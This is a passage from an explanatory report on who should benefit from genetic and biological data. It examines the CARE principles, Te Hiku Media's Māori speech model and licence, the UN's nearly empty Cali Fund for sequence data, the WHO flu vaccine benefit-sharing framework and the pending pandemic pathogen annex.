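In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, about $17,000 each. The members had first asked for tens of millions, according to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*. The board also promised to return the remaining blood and to help raise money for scholarships, a high school and a clinic. About two dozen papers based on the blood samples remained published.

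### A patient charity with a patent

PXE International had terms in place before the discovery. Pseudoxanthoma elasticum (PXE) is an inherited disease in which calcium builds up in certain tissues and can damage sight, blood vessels and the gut. The charity, led by Sharon Terry, who has two children with PXE, recruited families and set up its own blood and tissue bank. Researchers who wanted the samples therefore had to deal with the families as an organised group.

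Terry also worked in the laboratory with University of Hawaii scientists, who helped find the gene in 2000. In August 2004 the US patent office named her as one of five inventors. The four scientists assigned their rights to the university, which gave the charity the lead in licensing, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Patient group awarded gene patent*. The charity wanted genetic tests to be cheap and widely available rather than a source of income. The Canavan families in the Greenberg case had hoped for the same but never put it in a contract.

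The patent gave the charity control over who could offer a test, but it did not produce a cure. An undated page by PXE International lists three candidate drugs, only one of which had gone through extensive tests in cells and mice. Other patient groups cannot copy the patent strategy exactly, because in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that isolating a natural gene does not make it patentable. They can still set up a tissue bank and agree terms before handing anything over.

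### Data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands, languages and knowledge, wherever it is stored. It goes beyond a share of income because it includes the power to refuse use of the data.

Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, turned the claim into four principles:

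- **Collective benefit:** the people whose data it is should gain from its use as a group.
- **Authority to control:** they should decide how others collect, share and use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should be able to show how their work supports the people it came from.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later reuse.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* responds to an earlier set of principles called FAIR, which asks researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. It objects that FAIR encourages sharing while ignoring history and differences in power. A public archive of Havasupai gene sequences could have met every FAIR requirement and still allowed the migration research. But CARE has no legal force of its own, and it does not settle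 who holds authority when members of a people disagree.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has applied these ideas to an AI model. It had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software to transcribe them. Many of the speakers belonged to a generation whose grandchildren were trying to relearn the language.

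Training the speech model required new recordings paired with exact text. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders, who came to the station and read phrases aloud. It then ran a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, producing more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The speakers knew beforehand that their recordings would train the model.

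Te Hiku holds the recordings under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence limits use of the data to purposes that benefit Māori. ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, reports that the licence also governs Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organisations. Te Hiku runs the model itself and offers it through an online service, so customers can have recordings transcribed without receiving the model's weights.

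Te Hiku Media applies the same idea to customers of its transcription tool, Kaituhi. The tool's *Kaitiakitanga License* leaves guardianship of each recording with whoever submitted it. That person may let Te Hiku use the recording to improve the service if doing so fits the customs attached to it. A family could transcribe a grandmother's stories and keep them out of later training.

Large technology companies tried to buy rights to Te Hiku's work, but Te Hiku refused. *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* (Gazibara) quotes Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku's chief executive, recalling that the authorities had beaten the language out of his people's grandparents and saying that the companies now "want to sell our language back to us as a service". A failed project had also given him a practical reason for caution. In 2017 a campaign with Google and Vodafone gathered more than 67,000 place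 names for a pronunciation app. Waatea News (2022) reported that Google eventually told its partners that its voice platform could not recognise Māori.

Te Hiku works with outsiders on its own terms. In 2023 it joined with a New Zealand charity to explore a synthetic Māori voice for people who use speech devices, with support from the government's Māori development ministry, Te Puni Kōkiri (2023). Its speakers have received tools instead of money, including the transcription service and Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation.

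The New Zealand government pays for much of this. Its business ministry is funding Papa Reo, a seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. The article described the project as still running in November 2025, two years after the country changed its government. That is some evidence that the project can last, though Te Hiku will need other money when the grant ends.

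Refusing the companies has not stopped them from offering Māori-language tools. In 2024 Jones criticised the tools that OpenAI and Google already offered, saying that no proficient speakers had helped to make them. Scoop (2024) reported 92% accuracy for Te Hiku's tools and called them the best in the world. That lead depends on Te Hiku's recordings being better than those the companies can find elsewhere, and it could shrink as general models improve.

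### Could a nation do the same?

The rooibos levy would be the easiest of these arrangements for a country to copy. It has one rate and a few payers, it applies to a product that people already buy, and the government can make payment a condition of doing business. But raw rooibos has a market price, and most web text and patient records do not, so a levy on AI would have to apply to the companies' sales. A 1.5% levy on a company with sales of £1 billion a year would raise £15 million, or about 26p for each of England's 57 million patients. A government would do better to spend that on services than to divide it among patients.

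A state would find it easier to distribute benefits than the San and Khoi trusts did, because it already has a treasury and a list of its citizens. It can also afford lawyers. But it is likely to share the weakness that small rooibos farmers describe, which is that a national body can sign for people who do not feel it represents them, as Iceland's parliament did with health records.

The consent is the hardest part of Te Hiku's approach to reproduce. Its 2,500 speakers volunteered for a purpose they shared. Even so, they were a tiny fraction of Māori, and other Māori communities might have chosen differently. A whole country's patients share no single purpose, but a health service could still write a purpose into every contract, as Te Hiku does.

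The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* suggests that the emphasis on collective benefit and control is relevant to research beyond Indigenous communities. Collective benefit is easy to apply to a whole nation, but authority to control is harder, because Indigenous peoples developed that principle partly to protect themselves from governments. If the New Zealand government claimed every recording made in the country as a national asset, it could use the language of data sovereignty to take control of Te Hiku's recordings.

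## Why is the fund for nature's genetic data nearly empty?

The Cali Fund, through which the United Nations asks companies around the world to pay for using genetic data from nature, had collected $7,085 by October 2026, twenty months after it opened. Its designers had hoped for $1 billion a year. By comparison, the levy on rooibos tea raises about $700,000 a year from ten processors in one country. Governments created the fund because their earlier permit system did not cover data, but companies can still get the data without paying.

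### Permits and contracts

For a long time, botanists and seed companies collected plants abroad without asking permission. A 1983 agreement at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) called plant genetic resources a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction. Poorer countries, which hold most of the world's species, objected that foreign companies took plants for free and patented what they made from them.

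Governments responded by adopting the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) in May 1992, and it now has 196 parties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) lists the treaty's aims as conserving nature, using it sustainably and sharing fairly the benefits that come from genetic resources. The United States signed the CBD but never ratified it, so many of the largest drug and biotechnology companies have their headquarters in a country the treaty does not bind.

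The Convention recognises each state's authority over the genetic resources on its territory. A company that wants to collect soil bacteria in Kenya must get the government's consent and agree terms with it, such as a fee or a royalty. In a well-known early deal on similar terms, the American drug company Merck paid INBio, a Costa Rican research institute, about $1 million for samples in 1991 and promised royalties on any drugs that came from them. No such drug reached the market, so INBio received no royalties.

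A government could refuse a permit, but it could do little once a sample had left the country. South Africa's research council patented an extract of hoodia without telling the San, and a foreign company with a smuggled plant was even harder to pursue. Governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol in 2010 to close this gap, and it took effect in October 2014. It requires countries to check that companies doing research there obtained their samples legally. In the European Union, for example, a company must declare this at the final stage of developing a product.

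Countries still negotiate access case by case under the Protocol. A company that wants to screen microbes from 30 countries may need 30 agreements before anyone knows whether the microbes are useful. University biologists also have to do this paperwork, though they rarely earn anything from what they collect.

### How sequence data got round the rules

The Convention defines genetic material as material "containing functional units of heredity", which includes a leaf, a seed or a tube of bacteria. A computer file with the letters A, C, G and T contains information about heredity but no genes, so many governments and companies concluded that the rules did not apply to such files, which the UN calls digital sequence information (DSI).

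Companies can get around the rules in a few steps. A biologist collects a bacterium with a permit, reads its DNA and publishes a paper. Most journals require her to put the sequence in one of three public databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, which share their contents and let anyone download them for free. A company on another continent finds a useful gene in one of them, orders a synthetic copy from a DNA manufacturer and puts it into yeast. No sample crosses a border, so the company doesn't need a permit.

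Regeneron, an American drug company, developed its Ebola treatment Inmazeb partly by injecting mice with DNA that encoded a protein from the strain in the 2014 West African outbreak. It could work from the published sequence, which was rightly made freely available because a delay would have led to more deaths. But the countries where people had died had no contract with Regeneron, which later sold the drug.

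Some countries extended their laws to cover genetic sequences. Brazil's 2015 biodiversity law treats genetic information as part of the nation's genetic heritage and charges manufacturers up to 1% of net sales of a product that depends on it. But scientists and companies warned that requiring permits for data would wreck research. Biologists usually work out what a new gene does by comparing it with hundreds of millions of others, and they could not negotiate with all the countries those came from. For most of the databases' history, depositors did not have to say where a sample was collected.

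In Montreal in 2022, governments agreed on a compromise that kept the data open while asking companies to pay into a common fund. They settled the basic terms at COP16, their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia. CBD Secretariat (2024) describes a single "multilateral mechanism" for the whole world, with a global fund and a list of the industries that benefit from sequence data.

### A pool that governments had already tried

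Crop breeders had been using a shared pool of seeds since the 2000s. A new wheat variety can have dozens of ancestors from many countries, so separate contracts were even less practical for farming than for drugs. Under an FAO treaty that took effect in 2004, member countries put 64 food and forage crops into a shared system, where any breeder may take seeds under one standard contract without negotiating with the country of origin.

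If the breeder sells a variety and stops others from using it for research and breeding, usually with a patent, she owes the treaty's fund 0.77% of sales. If she leaves it open to other breeders, payment is voluntary. A patented variety with $10 million in sales would therefore bring in $77,000, while the same variety under plant variety protection, a right common in Europe that lets rivals breed from a protected plant, might bring in nothing.

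The fund received its first substantial payment from sales in 2018, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when the vegetable seed company Nunhems paid $119,083 for ten varieties. At the standard rate, that corresponds to about $15 million in sales, in an industry that sells roughly $50 billion of seed a year. Governments have supplied most of the fund's money. Norway, for example, gives an amount equal to 0.1% of the value of seed sold there.

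Breeding takes a decade or more, so some delay in payments was inevitable. The bigger problem was that companies could avoid the charge by using their own seed collections, buying seeds from outside the system or choosing a form of protection that did not trigger payment. Farmers and breeders still gained from the pool, because gene banks handed out millions of samples. The money was supposed to help farmers in poor countries conserve the crops that breeders depend on.

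### What the Cali Fund asks companies to pay

Negotiators in Cali tried to avoid these problems by charging companies rather than individual products, so nobody has to trace a gene to a country or wait for a new variety to sell. The founding decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), applies to companies that use sequence data, directly or indirectly, in drugs, cosmetics, food supplements, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and data services that include AI. Universities and public databases do not have to contribute.

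Small companies are exempt too. A company should pay only if, on average over three years, it exceeds at least two of these limits:

- total assets of $20 million
- annual sales of $50 million
- annual profit of $5 million

The suggested contribution is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A drug company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would owe $10 million based on revenue or $20 million based on profit, and would presumably choose the lower figure. A company with a profit margin below 10% would owe less based on profit.

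| Company | Revenue | Profit | 0.1% of revenue | 1% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | $10 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| Seed company with thin margins | $10 billion | $500 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| AI company that loses money | $1 billion | None | $1 million | Nothing |

The last row has the same flaw as deCODE's profit share in Iceland, because a growing company that reports no profit owes nothing.

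A company that pays receives a certificate for that year, meant to show that it has shared the benefits of the sequence data it used. At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities for needs they identify. The rest is mainly for conservation in developing countries. The CBD Secretariat's *Multilateral Mechanism and the Cali Fund* recommends the fund to companies as a way to show leadership and manage risk.

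### Seven thousand dollars

The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists the three companies that had paid by 20 October 2026. The British enzyme company Prozomix gave $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085 and the British company TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had promised another $3,571. If the three paid 0.1% of revenue, their sales were between $1 million and $5 million, far below the size at which companies are expected to pay.

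At 0.1% of revenue, reaching the $1 billion target would take companies with total revenue of $1 trillion. The world's drug industry alone sells more than that, so the target was not absurd. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the UN's range went up to $10 billion a year. That would take $10 trillion in revenue, so the UK BioIndustry Association, a trade group, had reason to call the expectations "unrealistically high". But high expectations don't explain why the fund's total is less than $10,000.

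### Why companies have not paid

Payment is voluntary. African and Latin American countries had wanted a binding system in Cali, but the decision made there only invites governments to pass laws or offer incentives that encourage companies to contribute. A conference of the Convention cannot tax companies, so a compulsory charge needs a national law. A policy adviser at the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that no country had such a law for the fund or was discussing one. Companies in the listed industries can also say they don't use sequence data without having to prove it.

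Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told AFP that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. For the drug maker in the example, $10 million is 0.5% of profit, too little to give a rival a serious advantage. But its managers would have to justify the payment to shareholders, and a company gets the same data whether or not it pays. The payment becomes harder to justify with each rival that doesn't pay, so even companies that would accept a charge on everyone have a reason to wait.

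Companies also fear paying twice. Suppose a cosmetics maker sells $1 billion of products a year, including $100 million of a cream that falls under Brazil's law. It could owe Brazil $1 million and the Cali Fund another $1 million, of which $100,000 would be for the cream. The overlap is small here, but it would grow if other countries copied Brazil. If ten countries each charged 1% on the same product, they would take a tenth of its sales.

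A certificate could remove this fear only if governments accepted it in place of their own charges, and many do not want to give up the power to charge. According to *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* (Ramakrishnan, 2024), India secured changes in the last hours at Cali that helped developing countries keep their sovereign rights over genetic resources. Keeping the power to charge directly was reasonable because those governments had seen little money from global schemes, but it left companies unsure what their payment would buy.

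The drug industry objects to the fund's design. Sherrington and Healy of DeSmog, an investigative site critical of industry lobbying, quote a submission from the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA). The IFPMA called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale and described the rates as premature and "commercially unrealistic". It wants companies to decide how much to give, and it wants a guarantee that contributions will replace any payments for sequence data under national or international law.

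An IFPMA director told AFP that the fund relies on wrong assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. The objection has some merit, because most drugs act on human proteins and the Convention does not cover human genes. A company whose best-selling drug came entirely from human biology would still pay on all its revenue. Defenders of the fund can answer that "indirect use" is common in modern laboratories. For decades, researchers copying DNA have relied on an enzyme from a bacterium first found in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. Still, total revenue is a crude measure of how much a company benefits from such use.

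However, the IFPMA's objections to the rates do not explain why the large companies have paid nothing. The rates are only indicative, so a company that thought 0.1% was too high could have paid 0.01%. The IFPMA also wants a guarantee that payment will stay voluntary, so a redesign on its terms might raise no more money.

There are also doubts about how the fund will spend the money. A director at WWF-India told AFP that safeguards over spending were the main hurdle companies raised. *Highlights and images for 12 August 2026* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026) reports that many developing countries at talks in Nairobi complained of a lack of transparency in how the fund had been set up. These worries might delay a cautious company, but resolving them would not give it a reason to pay.

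Landry thinks it is too early to call the Cali Fund a failure. The crop treaty took far longer to receive its first large payment, but breeders first had to develop and sell new varieties. Payments to the Cali Fund can be based on existing revenue, so large companies could have paid in its first year.

### What governments decided in Yerevan

The fund's future was one of the hardest subjects at the next conference, COP17, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. In *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information*, his invitation to ministers for talks on 28 October, the COP17 president asked whether the fund should start operating now or wait until governments had refined its rules. He also asked whether companies should pay on all their revenue or could choose to count only products that use sequence data.

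The second question could be worth millions to the drug maker with $10 billion in revenue. If a tenth of its sales came from products that use sequence data, charging only for those products would cut its payment from $10 million to $1 million. Charging by product would answer the IFPMA's complaint about drugs based on human genes. But someone would have to decide which products count, and the fund's designers charged whole companies to avoid that.

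The president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, largely postponed the choice. It kept the rates of 1% and 0.1% and asked for a study of charges based on products and services. A new working group would consider the study and make recommendations to COP18, the 2028 conference in Ecuador, where governments are due to review the whole mechanism. The draft also invited governments and others to explain how they interpret "direct and indirect use", two years after the term entered the rules.

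The draft allowed the fund's steering committee to issue certificates on a temporary basis to encourage companies to pay. But it did not change national laws on access and benefit-sharing. Governments would still have to decide whether to give the certificates any legal effect, so a company that paid in 2027 could hold a certificate that Brazil or India did not recognize.

The draft also set a formula for paying out money before 2028, but the formula would apply only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had. Two or three of the world's largest drug companies could supply that much in a year if each paid 0.1% of its revenue.

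If the fund reached $150 million, $75 million would go to developing countries and countries in transition. The formula divides 20% of that equally, 70% by an index of each country's importance for biodiversity, and 10% by income, with poorer countries getting more. The choice of formula greatly affects who gains. Suppose 150 countries qualify, and a large tropical country has 5% of the total index score while a small island state has 0.05%. Each would get $100,000 from the equal portion, but the large country would get about $2.6 million from the biodiversity portion and the island state about $26,000.

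| How $75 million is divided | Large tropical country | Small island state |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| By biodiversity index alone | $3.75 million | $37,500 |
| Draft formula, before the part based on income | $2.73 million | $126,250 |

Paying each country by the number of its sequences in the databases would favor the United States, China, Canada and Japan. These four countries have done much of the sequencing, and more than half of the sequences with a recorded country come from them. The biodiversity index instead bases each country's share on what lives there, regardless of who sequenced it.

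The other $75 million would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, with 90% for those in developing countries and countries in transition and 10% for those in developed countries. The money could reach them through governments, institutions the communities choose, or both. Direct payment would avoid relying on governments that some communities distrust, but it would not avoid disputes over representation like the one among rooibos farmers.

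Governments approved all the major texts after a closing session of nearly 12 hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The terms described here come from the president's draft, which delegates could still amend in that session, as India had done in Cali. Even the draft placed no obligation on companies. The CBD Secretariat's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from sources other than the Cali Fund, which it did not mention.

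### AI models trained on the public databases

AI makes the older systems harder to use, because a model can learn from the databases and then work without them. Evo 2, the open model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, learned by predicting the next letter in a sequence. To predict well, the model has to learn patterns, such as which parts of a gene rarely change from one species to another. These are usually the parts an organism cannot live without, so the model can also help identify harmful mutations in human genes.

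The patterns come from comparing many species, so no single species or country accounts for them. The model's outputs have no country of origin either. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of them worked in the laboratory. Applying the Nagoya Protocol would require deciding which government should have granted a permit for a virus that had never existed in nature.

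The Cali Fund's main advantage for AI is that its charge depends on a company's revenue, so no one has to work out which of nine trillion letters led to a product. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet owns, builds on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and was trained on public databases of their structures and sequences. In January 2024 the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic a combined $82.5 million upfront. A charge of 0.1% on that sum would be $82,500, more than eleven times the total the fund had collected, although the fund's size limits might exempt a company that has had large income for so few years.

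The uncertainty about "indirect use" matters most for companies like these. A drug company might use an open model such as Evo 2 without downloading a single sequence from a database. A general chatbot may have learned some genetics from the web, and its developer might earn $100 million of its $10 billion revenue from biologists. A 0.1% charge would be $10 million on all its revenue, or $100,000 on its sales to biologists. The larger charge seems too much for what genetic data contributed to the chatbot, while the smaller one depends on the company's own estimate of who its customers are.

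Some AI companies already pay source countries, but through contracts rather than the fund. Basecamp Research, a London company, collects samples in more than 20 countries under agreements with governments, parks and local researchers. It trains its own models on the resulting sequences and gives its partners support and a promise of royalties. These agreements resemble the Merck deal of 1991, except that the samples are used to train a model rather than to search for individual drugs.

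Basecamp has a commercial reason to pay, because its contracts give it sequences that rivals cannot download. Vaccine makers have one too, because the World Health Organization scheme they pay into gives them access to flu viruses. A company that pays into the Cali Fund gets only data it already had. This difference probably explains why the fund is nearly empty better than the rates do, since the rates are low and companies have not paid even part of them.

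One drawback of such contracts is that they reward a company for keeping sequences private, whereas public databases made AlphaFold and Evo 2 possible. They also pay only the countries that a company chooses to visit, and a country gets nothing for sequences of its species that biologists published twenty years ago.

The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, wants source countries and communities to have a real say in how sequence data is generated, accessed and used, as well as an income from it. Its statement at the end of COP17, reproduced in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), warns that the mechanism could become another way to extract and sell genetic resources without consent. Governments could still give source countries and communities that say over samples that nobody has collected yet, by attaching conditions to the permits. For the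 trillions of letters of DNA already online, a payment required by national law is more realistic. A few large markets could impose one on every company that sells there, including American companies, whose government never joined the Convention.

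## Why did vaccine makers agree to pay for flu viruses?

Flu vaccine makers pay the World Health Organization (WHO) about $28 million a year, nearly 4,000 times what the voluntary Cali Fund has collected altogether. The largest have also signed contracts to provide part of their output in the next flu pandemic. They agreed to this after Indonesia refused to hand over its viruses.

### Indonesia stops sending samples

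Since 1952, national laboratories had sent flu viruses to a network run by the WHO. Its specialist centres tracked how the viruses were changing, chose strains for vaccines and gave them to manufacturers for free. The manufacturers sold most of the vaccine to rich countries.

In 2006 Indonesia had more new human cases of H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and about four in five of the people known to have caught it there died. That December it stopped sending virus samples, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026). The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, defended the refusal in early 2007, after learning that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking Indonesia. She argued that the country was supplying the virus for a vaccine it could not afford.

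Critics replied that Supari was putting everyone at risk, including Indonesians. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people, scientists without recent samples might have noticed weeks late. The danger was real, but her refusal to share samples also got governments to negotiate over a system that had barely changed in half a century. The 2009 swine flu pandemic showed that she had been right about who would get the vaccine. Rich countries bought most of the early supply, and most of the 78 million donated doses that the WHO delivered to 77 poorer countries arrived after the worst had passed.

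The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of talks.

### From the sample to the contract

The framework covers flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, but not ordinary seasonal flu. It works like this:

1. A national laboratory finds such a virus and sends a sample to the WHO network. A standard agreement covers transfers between the network's laboratories and tells them not to seek patents on the material.
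2. The network studies the virus and prepares a version that factories can grow safely.
3. A company that wants the material signs a contract with the WHO before receiving it.
4. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine output, sell at least 10% to the WHO at an affordable price, make similar promises about antivirals, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
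5. In a pandemic, the WHO would distribute the products according to need, so a country would not have to have supplied the virus to get them.

The vaccine commitments apply to doses as they leave the factory, so a company can't serve its rich customers first and donate what is left. Companies can negotiate what share of these doses is free. In 2012 GSK, one of the first to sign, promised 10% of its output, three-quarters of it free. Universities also sign contracts, but they only have to consider sharing benefits.

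By the early 2020s, the WHO had signed contracts with about 15 makers of vaccines and antivirals and with dozens of universities and research institutes. It estimated that the companies had promised more than 400 million doses of vaccine in total. If each person needed two doses, that would protect about 200 million people, or 2.5% of the world's population.

The annual payment is separate. Manufacturers that use the network together pay half of what it cost to run in 2010, which the WHO put at about $56.5 million. A formula divides the bill between them, and companies with larger flu sales pay more. They paid well over $200 million in the first decade. In a typical year the $28 million divides roughly as follows:

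| Use | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Running the scheme | 10% of the total | $2.8 million |
| Preparing countries, mainly through better laboratories and surveillance | 70% of the rest | $17.6 million |
| A reserve for responding to a pandemic | 30% of the rest | $7.6 million |

### Promises nobody has tested

The payments continued through Covid, but the pandemic did not trigger the contracts because Covid is caused by a coronavirus, not a flu virus. There has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so no company has had to deliver the promised vaccine. Nobody knows what price a company would call "affordable" if governments were outbidding one another for the same doses.

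A government might also prevent a company from keeping its promise. In 2009 the Australian government made the manufacturer CSL meet Australia's needs before it exported vaccine to the United States. The WHO's contracts bind companies, not the governments of the countries where their factories are, so a government facing its own epidemic could block export of the WHO's 10%.

### Why the companies signed

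Only a few companies make most of the world's flu vaccine, so the WHO could negotiate with each of them, and everyone would notice if one refused to pay. In 2011 the companies also needed the virus, because most of them grew it in hens' eggs. Almost every country sent its viruses to the same network, so a company that disliked the terms had nowhere else to get them. The WHO asked companies to sign before it gave them anything, when they had the most reason to agree.

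The price was also low, at $28 million a year, or about half a percent of roughly $5 billion in annual flu vaccine sales. The money gave the companies a more reliable supply of viruses and helped fund a network they would otherwise have needed to replace. The promise of 10% of output could cost them far more, but only in a pandemic, when they would be selling everything they could make.

Companies therefore had commercial reasons to accept the deal, but those reasons depended on controlling a physical object.

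### What changes when the virus is a file

The framework's definition of the materials it covers excludes genetic sequences. In March 2013, Chinese scientists posted the sequences of a new bird flu, H7N9, online. Researchers at Novartis and Synthetic Genomics used them to build the genes they needed and had a candidate vaccine virus within about a week, before any sample from China could have reached them. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the genome's publication.

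Anyone can get sequences from public databases, so no single organisation can insist on a contract. Newer methods also let more companies make vaccines, including some that have never dealt with the WHO network. Companies still need samples to test whether a vaccine works against the real virus, which leaves the WHO some bargaining power, but they can do much of the work before they need a sample.

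### The annex that was not ready

Covid led governments to seek a broader deal covering any pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left out its central part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and at least 60 must join before it takes effect (Greenup and Morich, 2025, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*).

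Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline. The assembly gave them another year and told them to produce legally binding contracts as well (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). In November they again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

Two plans have been under consideration since July 2026. Both would use a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, binding contracts with manufacturers, and a permanent identifier that follows each sample and its sequence, but they differ on who controls the data.

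The African countries' plan, *The Federated Model* (2026), would let each country choose the computers that store the sequences it supplies. A researcher would register once, send an analysis to the computer that holds the data, and get back only the results. A manufacturer would also sign a contract with the WHO to set aside 20% of its output in an emergency, donating half of that share and selling the other half at cost.

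The European Union's plan, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), would let each country choose among three levels of access, which it compares to traffic lights. At green, users get a sample with no benefit-sharing conditions. At orange, they commit to sign a contract, and at red, they must sign before getting access. Countries could also share pathogens outside the system.

| | Africa Group | European Union |
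|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are kept | With the supplying country or a host it chooses | In databases that the WHO recognises, some of them open |
| Downloads | None, even in an emergency | Allowed, depending on the database |
| When a manufacturer signs | Before access | Before access only if the supplying country insists |
| Sharing outside the system | Would create a way round the contracts | Allowed |

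The African plan tries to restore the conditions of 2011 by making a sequence as hard to take away as a tube of virus. Its designers also argue that because the AI "model comes to the data", automated systems could not harvest sequences in bulk.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. The results that users may take away include "variant calls", which list the places where a genome differs from a known reference. Anyone with the reference can use this list to recover most or all of the genome. A flu virus has only about 13,500 letters, so the list would be short. The plan could limit or check such results, but researchers need them to follow an outbreak. The plan also lets users take away "model outputs" without defining the term, so a company could argue that it covers the weights of a model trained there.

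Another dispute is about speed. The African plan cites a European genetic data project that answers similar queries in five to 30 minutes. That addresses the complaint about waiting for a single analysis, but a scientist comparing viruses from many countries would need every host's computers to be working during an emergency.

The EU and other industrialised countries say that demanding full contracts from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and push users towards other sources. Pakistan, speaking for a group of countries in November, answered that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan's point about trust between governments is fair, but it would matter less to a company that needs only the sequence itself.

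The EU's plan has the opposite weakness. Poorer countries could set their light to red, but a company could wait for another country to find the same virus and set its light to green. Because pathogens cross borders, the company would need only one generous or careless supplier. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the Third World Network, a campaign group that supports developing countries in the talks, objects that the plan lets samples move with no benefit-sharing conditions.

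Developing countries were still asking for binding contracts when talks resumed in September. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Indonesia, now speaking for a group of them, as saying there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (South Centre, 2026) proposes that countries should owe nothing until a minimum number of manufacturers have signed. That would protect them from sharing their viruses and then finding, as the Cali Fund's designers did, that few companies had joined.

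Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that works on access to medicines, has proposed that any company wanting to register or sell a pandemic product should have to show that it has a binding agreement with the WHO on supplying poorer countries. The rule would not depend on controlling access to pathogens, so it would still work if the company got the sequence from a public database or an AI model. South Africa made rooibos processors pay in a similar way, by controlling permission to do business.

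But the governments with the largest markets would have to impose the rule, and the United States has left the WHO and is not in the talks. A regulator might also hesitate to refuse a vaccine over missing paperwork during a pandemic, so governments would need to settle the agreements beforehand. Even so, the proposal depends less than either rival plan on keeping sequences from companies.

The annex could also affect the flu framework. Negotiators had been considering whether to exclude influenza, but in September they removed the note about this (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). If the annex covers flu, governments will have to decide which contracts apply. Replacing the existing contracts would put at risk the only agreement of this kind that companies already pay into.

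### America's separate deals

While these talks continued, the United States began making its own agreements with countries that receive its health aid. More than 30 have signed, mostly in Africa. Under a U.S. government template, for 25 years a country would send samples and genetic data on any pathogen with epidemic potential within five days of detecting it. Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens* reports that the aid runs only from 2026 to 2030.

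The public health case for sharing samples is that early samples help everyone recognise an outbreak, and the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) limits sharing to legitimate public health purposes. Either side can cancel the sample agreement with a year's notice (Bass, *Full Text of America First Global Health Strategy Specimen Sharing Agreement*), but the terms of the health data template continue for ten years after cancellation.

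Public Citizen, an American consumer group that has sued for the release of these documents, compared seven signed sample agreements with the template. The US promises the supplying country priority for a resulting product at the price America pays, but only after meeting American needs. The promise applies only if the product is based "primarily" on that country's samples. Uganda, Nigeria and Mozambique might therefore get no priority for a vaccine that combined their strains in equal parts.

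The template also lets the US pass samples to up to ten outside partners, which could be companies. Those companies would not have to sign anything with the country that supplied the virus. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda won the right to be told when the US shares their samples, but their versions dropped the limit of ten. If the WHO's annex takes effect, these agreements could let manufacturers get samples without going through the WHO or taking on the annex's obligations. At least 11 countries have signed them, while Kenya and Tanzania say they did not.

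### The challenge in Kenya

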